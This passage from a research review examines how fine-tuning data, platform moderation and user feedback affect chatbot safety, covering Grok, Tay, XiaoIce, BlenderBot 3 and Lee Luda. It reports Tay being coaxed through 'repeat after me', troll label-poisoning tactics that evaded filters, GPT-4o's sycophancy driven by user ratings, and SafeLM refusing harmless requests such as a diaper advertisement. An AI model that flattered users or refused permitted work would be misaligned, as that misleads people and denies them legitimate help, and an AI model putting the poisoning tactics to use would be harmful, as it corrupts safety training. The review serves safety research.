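| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 74.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 33.8 | 26.2 |

When GPT-4o-mini chose the tweets, Llama's risk rose by 22.4 points after training on the good ones and by 23.0 points after training on the bad ones, so almost all of the increase came from further training on tweets, whatever their quality. Averaged over the four models, training on tweets classed as junk by their content left risk only about 1 point higher than training on the control tweets, and for Qwen3 4B risk was lower. When tweets were classed as junk by engagement, the gap was about 12 points, mainly because of Llama and the smallest Qwen model.

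Xing and colleagues' follow-up tests on Llama suggest that much of this comes from how short the tweets are, which is no reason for a moderator to remove them. When they selected by length alone, long tweets left the risk almost unchanged at 61.2, and short tweets raised it to 89.8. When they selected by popularity alone, the risk was 64.8 for tweets with no reactions and 71.2 for popular ones. Popularity mattered more for reasoning. If short text weakens refusals, that would also explain why the high-quality tweets did so much damage, since only 1.3% of the tweets in the collection had more than 100 tokens.

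Abusive language is a poor explanation for the loss of safety. Xing and colleagues scored samples of the tweets with the classifier toxic-bert. When tweets were sorted by content, the junk was about three times as toxic as the control (0.054 against 0.017), yet both did equal damage to Llama's safety. When tweets were sorted by engagement, the difference in toxicity was smaller (0.052 against 0.031), but the difference in risk was much larger.

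They also trained Llama on the same amount of C4, the cleaned web text that Li and colleagues mixed with 4chan posts, and on a random sample of tweets. The risk was 75.2 after C4 and 83.1 after the random tweets, a difference of about 8 points. This is the experiment's closest comparison of ordinary social media with filtered web text. C4 itself raised the risk by 14 points, more than the long, unpopular tweets did.

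Differences this small may be partly chance. A random sample of tweets scored 83.1, though one would expect it to score near the unpopular and popular ones (64.8 and 71.2). Qwen2.5 7B's risk was 61.0 with 80% junk by engagement, but only 44.4 with 100%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured this variation directly by training five models in the same way on Alpaca and recording the range of their harmfulness scores. The judge's ratings can also be wrong. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of models that became incoherent after further training, which made automatic ratings of their safety unreliable. Ratings of a model that has lost 15 points in reasoning may be unreliable for the same reason.

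Further training can make a model less safe even when the text contains nothing harmful, as happened to Maini and colleagues' models after training on school mathematics. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), more attacks succeeded against Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after they were trained on mathematics, film-review sentiment or code. Adding harmful examples to the text made the models even less safe. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the loss of alignment as "a structural property of fine-tuning itself". *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote "I'm going to kill you if you vote in the election" after training on Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers that contained no threats.

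The no-tweets score of 61.4 probably already includes some of this damage, because Llama had been trained on Alpaca by then. So the experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests: short, popular tweets make models worse at reasoning, and they make some models less safe than long, unpopular tweets do. The experiment gives little reason to think that misleading or abusive tweets harm a model's safety more than other tweets of the same length.

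### Partial recovery

Xing and colleagues call the damage persistent. They took the Llama model trained on tweets classed as junk by their engagement and trained it further on up to 50,000 Alpaca examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Its AdvBench risk fell from 27.4 to 17.4 points above that of the model trained without tweets, and its step-by-step reasoning score was still 17.3 points below that model's. Further pretraining on C4 or control tweets helped less.

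The researchers chose Alpaca, a general collection, to avoid training for their own tests. They didn't try the post-training developers use to teach refusals, which might restore more of the lost safety. They also measured recovery against the model that had seen no tweets, so some of the remaining gap would have been there even with harmless tweets.

The effect of the tweets also depends on the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the model trained only on junk scored 87.6 on RULER instead of 71.0. It also learned to predict the tweets less well.

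These results come from training an already finished model on tweets. Text added this late has an outsized influence, as with the state news that Waight and colleagues added to Llama 2. The same 1.2 million tokens would make up less than a ten-millionth of a 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus. Xing and colleagues say that their results apply to developers who update a model with newly collected posts, and that they weren't trying to imitate pretraining from scratch, where other text would dilute the junk.

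### Popular posts and unmoderated posts

Engagement measures amplification, which is how widely a platform and its users spread a post. Moderation overlaps with amplification when a platform demotes posts so that fewer people see them. Otherwise the two can vary independently. For example, a hateful post that nobody reads is neither moderated nor amplified, and a joke with a million likes may break no rule. Popular posts may get more scrutiny, because more people see them and can report them.

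Xing and colleagues drew their junk and control tweets from the same collection and did not select them by how strictly they had been moderated. Both sets contain only tweets that were still available to collect. It is also unclear whose rules applied. The researchers date the collection to 2010, but Twitter limited tweets to 140 characters until 2017, and hardly any English tweet that short could have more than 100 tokens.

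To test moderation, researchers would need two sets of posts of similar length and popularity, one that includes the posts moderators removed and one that doesn't. Ye and colleagues showed that researchers can collect such text by recording Reddit comments. Xing and colleagues warn against applying their results to other platforms, and suggest studying heavily moderated ones in future work.

### Models trained on 4chan

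In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, further trained GPT-J, an open model, on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He released the result as GPT-4chan and used it to run bots on the board. "The model was good — in a terrible sense," he said in his video, as quoted by The Next Web, and he described its output as a perfect blend of the board's offensiveness, nihilism and distrust.

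Kilcher also ran the model through a standard set of tests and, according to The Gradient, emphasised that it slightly outperformed other models on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of picking the most truthful answer. A model's language and its other behaviour can therefore move in different directions, but the higher score hasn't proved to be a general effect of 4chan text. The developer frzr-labs later trained Qwen2.5 7B on more than two million threads from the same board, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.3 to 48.5. Its preference for stereotyped sentences rose slightly, from 66.5% to 68.9%, while its accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgement rose by about a point.

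Neither project trained a second model on the same amount of ordinary text, so their results don't separate the effect of 4chan text from that of further training. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment included this comparison, but its clearest results concern toxic language. They don't show whether 4chan text makes a model more willing to help with a crime.

### Hate speech on X after 2022

X became more loosely moderated after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. The Wire recounts that in November he dismissed outsourced moderators who tracked abuse, and a month later he disbanded the Trust and Safety Council, an outside advisory group. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) examined posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023. The weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before it, and stayed higher until at least May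 2023.

The increase began just before Musk took over, and the researchers had little information about what changed inside the company, so they don't firmly conclude that the purchase caused it. Their figures also end before xAI, Musk's AI company, released the first version of Grok in November 2023.

For a training corpus, the absolute share of hate speech matters more than how much that share has grown. If 0.2% of posts had been hateful, a 50% rise would bring that to 0.3%, far below the share of 4chan text in Li and colleagues' experiment. A model trained on a 2023 crawl of X would not necessarily have been noticeably ruder than one trained on a 2021 crawl, especially if the developer filtered the text.

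### What the evidence from Grok supports

Posts on X can affect Grok's answers because the model may have learned from them in training and because it reads posts while composing an answer. Its answers also depend on xAI's system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. These instructions also affect how Grok treats the posts it reads.

The evidence about training is the weakest. Musk complained in June 2025 that there was "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data, as Axios reported in *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). He proposed having Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retraining it on that. His remarks show that he sees training text as a cause of answers he dislikes, but they don't establish how many X posts Grok learned from or how xAI filtered them. Retraining on a rewritten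 corpus would also reduce the influence of X's moderation on the model and increase that of xAI's editing.

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to the code around the bot, "independent of the underlying language model". It said old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI said an outdated instruction in the system prompt had led the bot to mirror the tone and context of posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that another instruction began "You tell it like it is".

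xAI had an interest in blaming a few lines of text rather than its model, but the timing supports its account. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* makes the point that training data wouldn't explain why Grok became so antisemitic after a single update. A company could also switch from one trained model to another within a day, so timing alone doesn't settle the matter, and one expert told Engadget that it was hard to be sure without knowing what was in the training data.

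If xAI's account is right, the instruction and the posts together caused the bot's behavior. A bot told to mirror posts on a strictly moderated platform would mostly mirror civil ones, so loose moderation could have made the episode worse without changing what the model had learned. It is impossible to say how much worse, because on any platform a user can provoke a bot with an extremist post before someone deletes it.

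A week later xAI described a problem with its newer model, Grok 4, that came from web search results. Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme (Willison, 2025). The earlier bot's output had thus reached its successor through search, without any retraining. When a user asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI responded by changing the system prompt to tell the model to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of past versions of Grok.

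Instructions have also altered Grok's answers in less dramatic ways. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI engineer confirmed to users that the company had reverted the change. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change to the prompt.

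Outside such episodes, Grok's public replies have been fairly civil. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 conversations involving Grok on X between March and October 2025 for *@GrokSet*. The classifier Detoxify flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, mostly for obscenity or casual rudeness. When the researchers read the flagged replies, they found two common causes, both in the text Grok was responding to. Some users had asked Grok to play a character. One, for example, wanted a message about floods in Nepal translated in the style of Snoop Dogg with added curse words. Other users had sworn at Grok, and it swore back while answering their question.

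The true rate is probably higher. X may have deleted the worst replies before the researchers collected them, and Detoxify found no threats or attacks on identity, even though the period includes 8 July. The sample may have missed most of that day. In July the researchers collected only about 150 conversations every six hours, which would be around 400 for the 16 hours of the incident.

Even an accurate rate wouldn't show what X's moderation does to Grok. Other companies' chatbots differ from Grok in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of moderation, and few of them answer strangers in public threads where people are trying to provoke them. xAI could test the effect of reading posts by keeping the model and prompt fixed while varying the posts it sees, for example by hiding those that a stricter platform would have removed. To test the effect of training on those posts,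 it would have to train two versions, one with them and one without.

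## What happens when a chatbot learns from the people who use it?

A chatbot can learn abuse from its users. Microsoft's Tay is the most famous example, but it is weak evidence because many of its worst tweets just repeated what people had typed. XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, ran for years on censored platforms without a similar scandal, but it differed from Tay in so many ways that censorship may have had little to do with the outcome. In better-documented cases, the developer's choice of which conversations to train on mattered a great deal. Users who broke no rules could also teach a chatbot bad habits.

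### A loop instead of a corpus

Users react to the chatbot they are helping to train, whereas a crawled page stays the same whatever model a developer trains on it. The operator blocks some of the users' messages, and the rest become training text or ratings. The developer then updates the chatbot, and the new version affects what users write next.

A simple formula shows what blocking can achieve in such a loop. Let $u_t$ be the share of users' messages that are abusive in round $t$, and $m_t$ the share of the chatbot's replies that are. Suppose abusive replies encourage abusive messages, so that $u_t = u_0 + g\,m_t$. The operator lets through a fraction $s$ of the abuse, and the share of abuse in the next version's replies is $k$ times the share in the messages it learned from. As long as most messages are harmless, this gives roughly

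$$m_{t+1} = k\,s\,(u_0 + g\,m_t).$$

If $ksg$ is below 1, the chatbot's share of abusive replies settles at

$$m^* = \frac{k\,s\,u_0}{1 - k\,s\,g}.$$

With $u_0 = 0.1$, $k = 0.5$, $g = 1$ and no blocking, 10% of replies end up abusive. If the operator blocks half of the abuse, that share falls by two thirds, to 3.3%, because each blocked message also prevents some later ones. If $ksg$ is above 1, abuse grows with every round until something outside the formula stops it.

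The value of $g$ is uncertain, and could even be negative if a polite chatbot tempts people to try harder to break it. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies how a system can learn from a mixture of honest and malicious users, but leaves open whether errors grow or correct themselves over repeated rounds of training.

### What counts as learning

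A chatbot can repeat a slur without having learned it. The user's words may have changed the model's parameters (also called weights), a database of replies, a set of notes about that user, or nothing.

A chatbot's parameters change only with further training, which usually happens long after the conversation. Meta put its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, collected conversations and retrained the model in large batches. Meta described the chatbot as learning continually, but Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that "the model is not updated online", so nothing a user typed could change its parameters that day.

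BlenderBot 3 could also store details from a conversation and use them later in that conversation. If a user mentioned having a black cat, for example, the program could save the sentence "I have a black cat". These stored details did not affect its conversations with other users.

*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), a paper by the chatbot's developers, reports that 70% of XiaoIce's responses came from a database of its past conversations. A reply from one person's chat could therefore reach a stranger without any retraining.

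Sometimes the text affects only the current reply, as when a user asks a chatbot to repeat a sentence or when Grok reads posts on X before answering. The reply can still do harm if it is public, but someone else who starts a new conversation the next week will get the same answers as before.

### Tay and XiaoIce

Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and gave it the manner of an American teenager. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data and that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that pranksters, many from the forums 4chan and 8chan, soon drew Tay into offensive conversations. Tay began posting racist and sexist tweets, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

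Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, blamed Tay's tweets on a "coordinated attack" that exploited a particular vulnerability, which he didn't describe. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

Anyone could make Tay tweet whatever they liked by telling it to "repeat after me". Mind Matters' *The New Politically Correct Chatbot Was Worse?* quotes an article in The Verge, which searched Tay's tweets, more than 96,000 in all, and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written. Tay wrote others without being told what to say. When a user in an otherwise ordinary chat asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism".

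The Verge didn't say what share of the offensive tweets were copies, and Microsoft deleted almost all of them. Even the Gervais reply doesn't prove that Tay had learned from its users that day, because Microsoft had already trained it on public text that could also have linked atheism with Hitler.

XiaoIce had been running in China since May 2014, and commentators quickly credited its better behaviour to the censored Chinese internet. Vanian argued that XiaoIce had learned language from a heavily regulated web, where local watchdogs would probably have shut down any trolls. Peter Bright of Ars Technica, quoted in Santa Clara University's *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us*, added that users restrain themselves for fear of losing their accounts. The same deterrence may have kept the supervised mental health chats civil. Bright offered his explanation as an intuition, though, and assumed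 that researchers were still looking for the real answer.

The explanation is plausible, but Microsoft also filtered XiaoIce. The chatbot answered one message about toppling the Communist Party with "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab." In November 2016, after reports that it dodged questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, Microsoft confirmed "filtering on a range of topics", as Lui (2016) reported in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*. The company didn't say which topics, or whether they were political.

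XiaoIce's design may have protected it even more. It didn't use a neural network to compose replies until August 2017, so at the time of Tay's launch it was choosing its chat replies from a database. Its developers could clean the database before anyone saw the replies. Zhou, Li and colleagues describe removing exchanges with inappropriate content and keeping only replies that suited XiaoIce's persona. They had based the persona on users who didn't swear, bully or make inappropriate requests. Most of these users were young women, so XiaoIce became a sympathetic 18-year-old girl with a sense of humour. (The paper describes the system in 2018, and some of these precautions may date from after Tay.)

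XiaoIce also had almost two years to improve before Tay appeared, and the reports don't describe an organised attack on it like the one on Tay. Censorship may still have helped. Part of XiaoIce's database came from social networks and forums, where censors had presumably removed some of the Chinese material. But a developer's own filter could have had the same effect.

Microsoft's other chatbots suggest that national censorship wasn't necessary. By August 2015 the company was running a version of XiaoIce in Japan, where the internet is much freer, and it was still running there in 2018. A few months after Tay, Microsoft released Zo, another English-language chatbot, and programmed it to avoid politics and religion. BuzzFeed News still got Zo to call the Quran "very violent", but Zo stayed in use for more than a year, and a writer at Quartz later complained that it was too prudish. Zo is a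 closer comparison with Tay than XiaoIce is, because it used the same language. The comparison is still imperfect, since people could talk to Zo on the messaging app Kik, away from Twitter's public threads.

Censorship didn't guarantee approved answers either. In the summer of 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed two chatbots, XiaoBing (XiaoIce's Chinese name) and Turing Robot's BabyQ, from its messaging app. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) cites a Financial Times report that XiaoBing had said its "China dream is to go to America", and that BabyQ had answered no when asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

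The evidence for these answers is a set of screenshots, and users may have asked many questions before getting an answer worth sharing. XiaoIce could have taken the replies from the database, composed them, or drawn on something the user had just said. But if the screenshots are genuine, XiaoIce still gave an answer that embarrassed its hosts after three years on censored platforms. The answers were civil but politically unwelcome, so an environment that kept the chatbot polite could still have failed to make its answers politically acceptable.

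### Helpers and trolls

Meta's work on BlenderBot 3 is much better evidence, because Meta published the conversations and compared several ways of learning from them. Meta used a classifier and a keyword list to check each user's message and each reply the model drafted. If the message or the reply looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject. Meta kept the conversations of users who agreed to share them, including the abusive ones.

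Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 of these conversations from the first 15 weeks. About 30% of participants were adversarial, meaning they tested the chatbot's limits or sent toxic messages. Paid annotators judged 23.0% of human messages in adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the others. The chatbot's replies were inappropriate 2.4% of the time in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in the others. Adversarial users therefore got inappropriate replies about four times as often, even though the model's parameters were the same for everyone.

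The number of trolls depended on how people had heard of BlenderBot 3. Before the launch, Meta recruited a small group through advertisements, and they were much less hostile than later users. After journalists and social media users began writing about the chatbot, many people came to argue about politics or to discuss Meta and its chief executive. A developer can also change users' behaviour through design. In LIGHT, an earlier text game from Meta, players received a score for staying in character, and most behaved well.

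Xu and colleagues then trained a smaller version of the chatbot, with 3 billion parameters, on different selections from the conversations. The table shows how a classifier trained to predict annotators' judgements scored the new replies. The training data for every row after the first also included some public conversation data, which made no real difference.

| Added to the training | Replies scored as good |
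|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% |
| Public conversation data only | 82.9% |
| Everything users wrote | 79.0% |
| Everything the chatbot wrote | 84.2% |
| Chatbot replies, sorted by users' ratings | 85.1% |
| Chatbot replies, sorted by a classifier trained on users' ratings | 89.5% |
| Chatbot replies, sorted by a classifier also trained on annotators' ratings and safety data | 90.4% |
| The same, with a second round on the new model's replies | 94.5% |

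In the sorted versions, training made the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely. Copying everything users wrote made the chatbot worse. Toxicity may not have been the only reason, since people talking to a chatbot also write differently from how a good chatbot should.

The scores in the last two rows are probably too high, because the classifier that sorted the training replies also graded the results. In a fairer test of the full model, which has 175 billion parameters, annotators rated 85.3% of the original chatbot's replies as good and 94.4% of those from BlenderBot 3x, the version Meta produced after three rounds of this training. That test used only conversations that were safe to begin with.

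Learning from good replies did not make the smaller model safer with abusive users. In the most hostile conversations, the share of its replies that were safe fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after this training. Xu and colleagues fixed this by training the model on conversations in which the chatbot had replied badly, with the bad reply replaced by a polite request to talk about something else. When they used the same sentence every time, 99.4% of replies in hostile conversations were safe, but the model also gave that sentence in ordinary conversations, and its quality score fell to 39.7%. After they varied the wording and trained the model not to change the subject when nothing was wrong, 99.6% of replies in hostile conversations were safe and the quality score returned to 90.4%.

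Similarly, Maini and colleagues improved safety more by adding refusals to harmful text than by removing the text. Without the trolls, Meta would have had fewer examples of the situations its chatbot needed to handle.

### Judging users as well as messages

Trolls can also give false ratings. Ju and colleagues measured the damage by training a small classifier to separate safe from unsafe messages, using 200 messages from simulated users. The honest users labelled every message correctly, and the trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The classifier's error rate rose from 4% with only honest users to 31% when half were trolls.

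The researchers' filters compared each user's labels with the predictions of a classifier trained on other messages. Removing every message where the two disagreed reduced the error to 19%. Removing all messages from users who disagreed with the classifier too often, and then the remaining suspicious messages, reduced it to 12%. Knowing exactly which labels were false would have reduced it to 8%.

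Another filter combined the two kinds of evidence in a single score. For a message $x$ from a user whose other messages are $U \setminus x$, it was

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(U \setminus x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the user's label, and $g$ (unrelated to the $g$ in the loop) is the average of $f$ over the user's other messages. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a message with $f(x) = 0.7$ from a user whose other messages average 0.2 gets a score of 0.45, so a filter that requires 0.5 would discard it. A platform that bans a repeat offender likewise may block harmless posts. On real messages from BlenderBot 3, scoring messages this way identified trolls more accurately than judging each message alone.

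None of the filters worked against trolls who sent only subtle abuse, free of obvious bad words, and labelled all of it safe. With these trolls, the error was 21% without a filter. Most filters raised it, and discarding suspicious users raised it to 38%. The experiment used a small classifier trained on very little data, and a chatbot trained on millions of conversations might be harder to mislead. But real trolls could easily use this tactic, since it takes no technical skill.

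### Abuse that was there before the users

In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot said it hated lesbians when users mentioned them. Scatter Lab suspended Lee Luda after 20 days and said it would discard the chatbot's data and algorithms, according to The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021).

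According to one press account in the AI Incident Database, users trained Luda to spread hatred by using its personalisation feature, which would make its case similar to Tay's. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, denied this in The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021), saying that the company did not immediately apply users' conversations to Luda's learning.

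The findings of South Korea's privacy regulator support Kim's claim, though he had an interest in making it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from the messaging app KakaoTalk, which it had collected from 600,000 people through two of its other apps. Luda drew its replies from 100 million stored messages by women in their twenties, so the hateful sentences most likely came from private chats that predated Luda. Users could still affect which of them it used by raising a subject or being hostile themselves.

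Private chats have no volunteer moderators, and people say things in them that they wouldn't post in public. Scatter Lab had blocked certain keywords, but Kim conceded that this couldn't prevent every inappropriate conversation. The Asia Business Daily reported that before relaunching Luda in October 2022, the company added a model to detect abuse and a system of penalties for users. Penalties may deter some users, but they don't remove hateful sentences already in the database.

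The chatbot Mitsuku had a stricter safeguard. It could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything it learned before Mitsuku could use it with everyone. Lauren Kunze, the chief executive of its maker, Pandorabots, told Quartz that trolls from 4chan had organised several failed attempts to corrupt Mitsuku. This is the company's account of its own product, but it is plausible because a supervisor would have had to approve what the trolls taught the chatbot.

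Human approval becomes impractical when a chatbot receives many messages. At five seconds a message, one person would need about 3,400 hours to review the 2.5 million user messages in the BlenderBot 3 conversations that Xu and colleagues analysed. XiaoIce had collected more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies by May 2018, which would take the same person over 4,700 years to review without a break. Developers of large chatbots therefore have to rely on samples or classifiers.

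### When users reward flattery

Users can also change a model by rating its responses, without supplying any text for it to copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

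The update used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added users' ratings as another signal. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The developer's weighting changed the result, even though users' tastes stayed the same.

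OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't catch the problem. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but their approval was a poor check on a model trained partly to please users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the system prompt two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

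OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the change came from the ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to how ChatGPT remembers users, and the company says only that each part of the update may have contributed. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Moderation would hardly have helped, because giving a thumbs-up to a compliment breaks no rule. Ju and colleagues' filters are meant to detect users whose labels are unusual, so they would miss a preference that most users share. OpenAI instead changed its own procedures, saying it would test for sycophancy before each launch and that doubts about a model's behaviour could block a release even when users' ratings were good.

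## Can a model behave as if aligned before any alignment training?

A model can behave as if aligned to some extent before any alignment training. In tests published in 2024, three base models, which had no post-training, refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions of the same models. Some of the base models' refusals probably come from ordinary human text, in which people often decline to help. But at least one of the developers had filtered its training text for safety, and newer training text also includes writing by chatbots that already refuse.

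Refusal is only one kind of aligned behaviour. In a test of deception and power-seeking, an ordinary base model did little better than chance until researchers added text about well-behaved AI systems to its training data.

### How base models refuse

The three models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. A base model only continues text, so the researchers presented each request as a message to an assistant and had the model write the reply. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

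This count is rough because it misses refusals worded differently, which are probably more common in base models than in chat models. The other replies were also not necessarily harmful, since base models sometimes repeat the question or write nonsense.

The researchers then tested whether chat training had created the ability to refuse or strengthened an existing one. They compared a model's activations on 32 harmful requests with its activations on 32 harmless ones. The average difference gave a direction that corresponds to refusing, much like the toxicity direction in the 4chan experiment. Adding such a direction to the base models' activations made the models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests. Directions taken from the chat models worked too, which suggests that the base models could already turn that signal into a refusal.

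Further tests on Qwen and Gemma indicated that the base and chat versions relied on the same direction, so chat training had mostly strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already produced. The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear. Its base version refused in a few blunt words, while its chat version gave long moral explanations, and chat training seems to have changed more inside the model.

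### The character in the prompt

How often a base model refuses depends heavily on the character its prompt sets up. Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, even though the description didn't mention refusing.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation for this kind of result. They propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many different characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In a base model, the prompt does most of the choosing. If $c$ stands for a character the model might simulate, the chance of a refusal is

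$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{refuse} \mid c).$$

Suppose there are only two characters, a professional helper who refuses 90% of harmful requests and a careless forum user who refuses 10%. If the prompt makes them equally likely, the model refuses half the time. If a longer description makes the helper 90% likely, the model refuses 82% of the time, with no change to its parameters. A base model's refusal rate therefore means little unless the prompt is also given. The alignment prior is the same idea applied to one character, the AI assistant.

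### Where the refusals come from

One explanation is that the models learned to refuse from ChatGPT refusals that people posted online after its release in November 2022 and that later web crawls collected. This could explain why Qwen's and Gemma's refusals often sounded like a chatbot's, but not why LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests, since Meta had collected its web text before ChatGPT existed. Pythia's corpus is also older than ChatGPT.

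Google filtered Gemma's pretraining text to make unsafe output less likely, which may explain some of the model's refusals. Such a filter can raise the share of refusals without adding any. Suppose that out of 100 documents containing a harmful request, 20 continue with a refusal and 80 with an answer. A filter that removes three quarters of the answers and a tenth of the refusals leaves 20 answers and 18 refusals, which raises the share of refusals from 20% to 47%. In practice, a filter may well remove the refusals too, because they sit next to harmful requests. That could be why the model that Maini and colleagues trained only on harmless documents complied more often than the one they trained on unfiltered text.

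The Qwen 1.5 base model may have learned to refuse from instruction data in its pretraining text. Alibaba has said that it included instructions and answers in the pretraining text of Qwen2, the next generation, along with text written by earlier Qwen models. If it did the same for Qwen 1.5, the "base" model had already been trained on many examples of an assistant answering instructions.

The last explanation is that people often refuse requests. "Sorry, I can't help with that" is a common reply on forums, usually from someone who doesn't know the answer. LLaMA 1 and Pythia often produced this kind of refusal, with replies that they didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. A model that often produces such replies will refuse some harmful requests by accident, so its refusal rate overstates how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

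LLaMA 1 and Pythia show that text from before ChatGPT is enough to produce some refusals. Their refusal rates differ so much, at about half and 13%, that we can say little about how many refusals such text produces. The other three explanations probably account for the smoother, more chatbot-like refusals of Qwen and Gemma, but no experiment has removed these sources one at a time.

Newer base models don't clearly refuse more often than older ones. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang et al., 2026) tested three newer models on harmful questions from BeaverTails. Llama 3 8B refused 48.0%, Qwen 2.5 7B 35.2% and Mistral 7B 15.6%. If chatbot text on the web were the main cause of refusals, these models should have refused much more often than LLaMA 1 did, although the studies used different requests. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama complied with 48.4%, Qwen with 32.7% and Mistral with 42.1%, and few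 companies would release an assistant with even the lowest of these rates.

### Refusals written by machines

Chatbot text on the web makes it harder to say what "before any alignment training" means. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests, ChatGPT's refusals spread across the web, and another company's crawler collected them. That company's base model may then refuse requests because of OpenAI's alignment training. AI-written text is part of the environment like any other text, but it carries habits that the AI's developer chose.

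Some developers now add such text deliberately. Maini and colleagues turned the most harmful web pages into dialogues in which one speaker makes a request and the other explains why it is inappropriate. They also replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher. This variety could help a model connect refusing with the request, not just with the word "Assistant".

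*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes another method, which adds reflections on safety to the pretraining text. This reduced the success rate of a set of attack prompts against the base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and a variant reduced it to 1.01%. But including refusals in pretraining can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM, the model from Maini and colleagues' project, declined to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate. It also refused to design a diaper advertisement, saying it wouldn't help with anything about children's products.

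These models behave well before post-training. But their developers moved the alignment training to an earlier stage, so the models are weak evidence of what ordinary text would have produced.

### What models learn from text about AI

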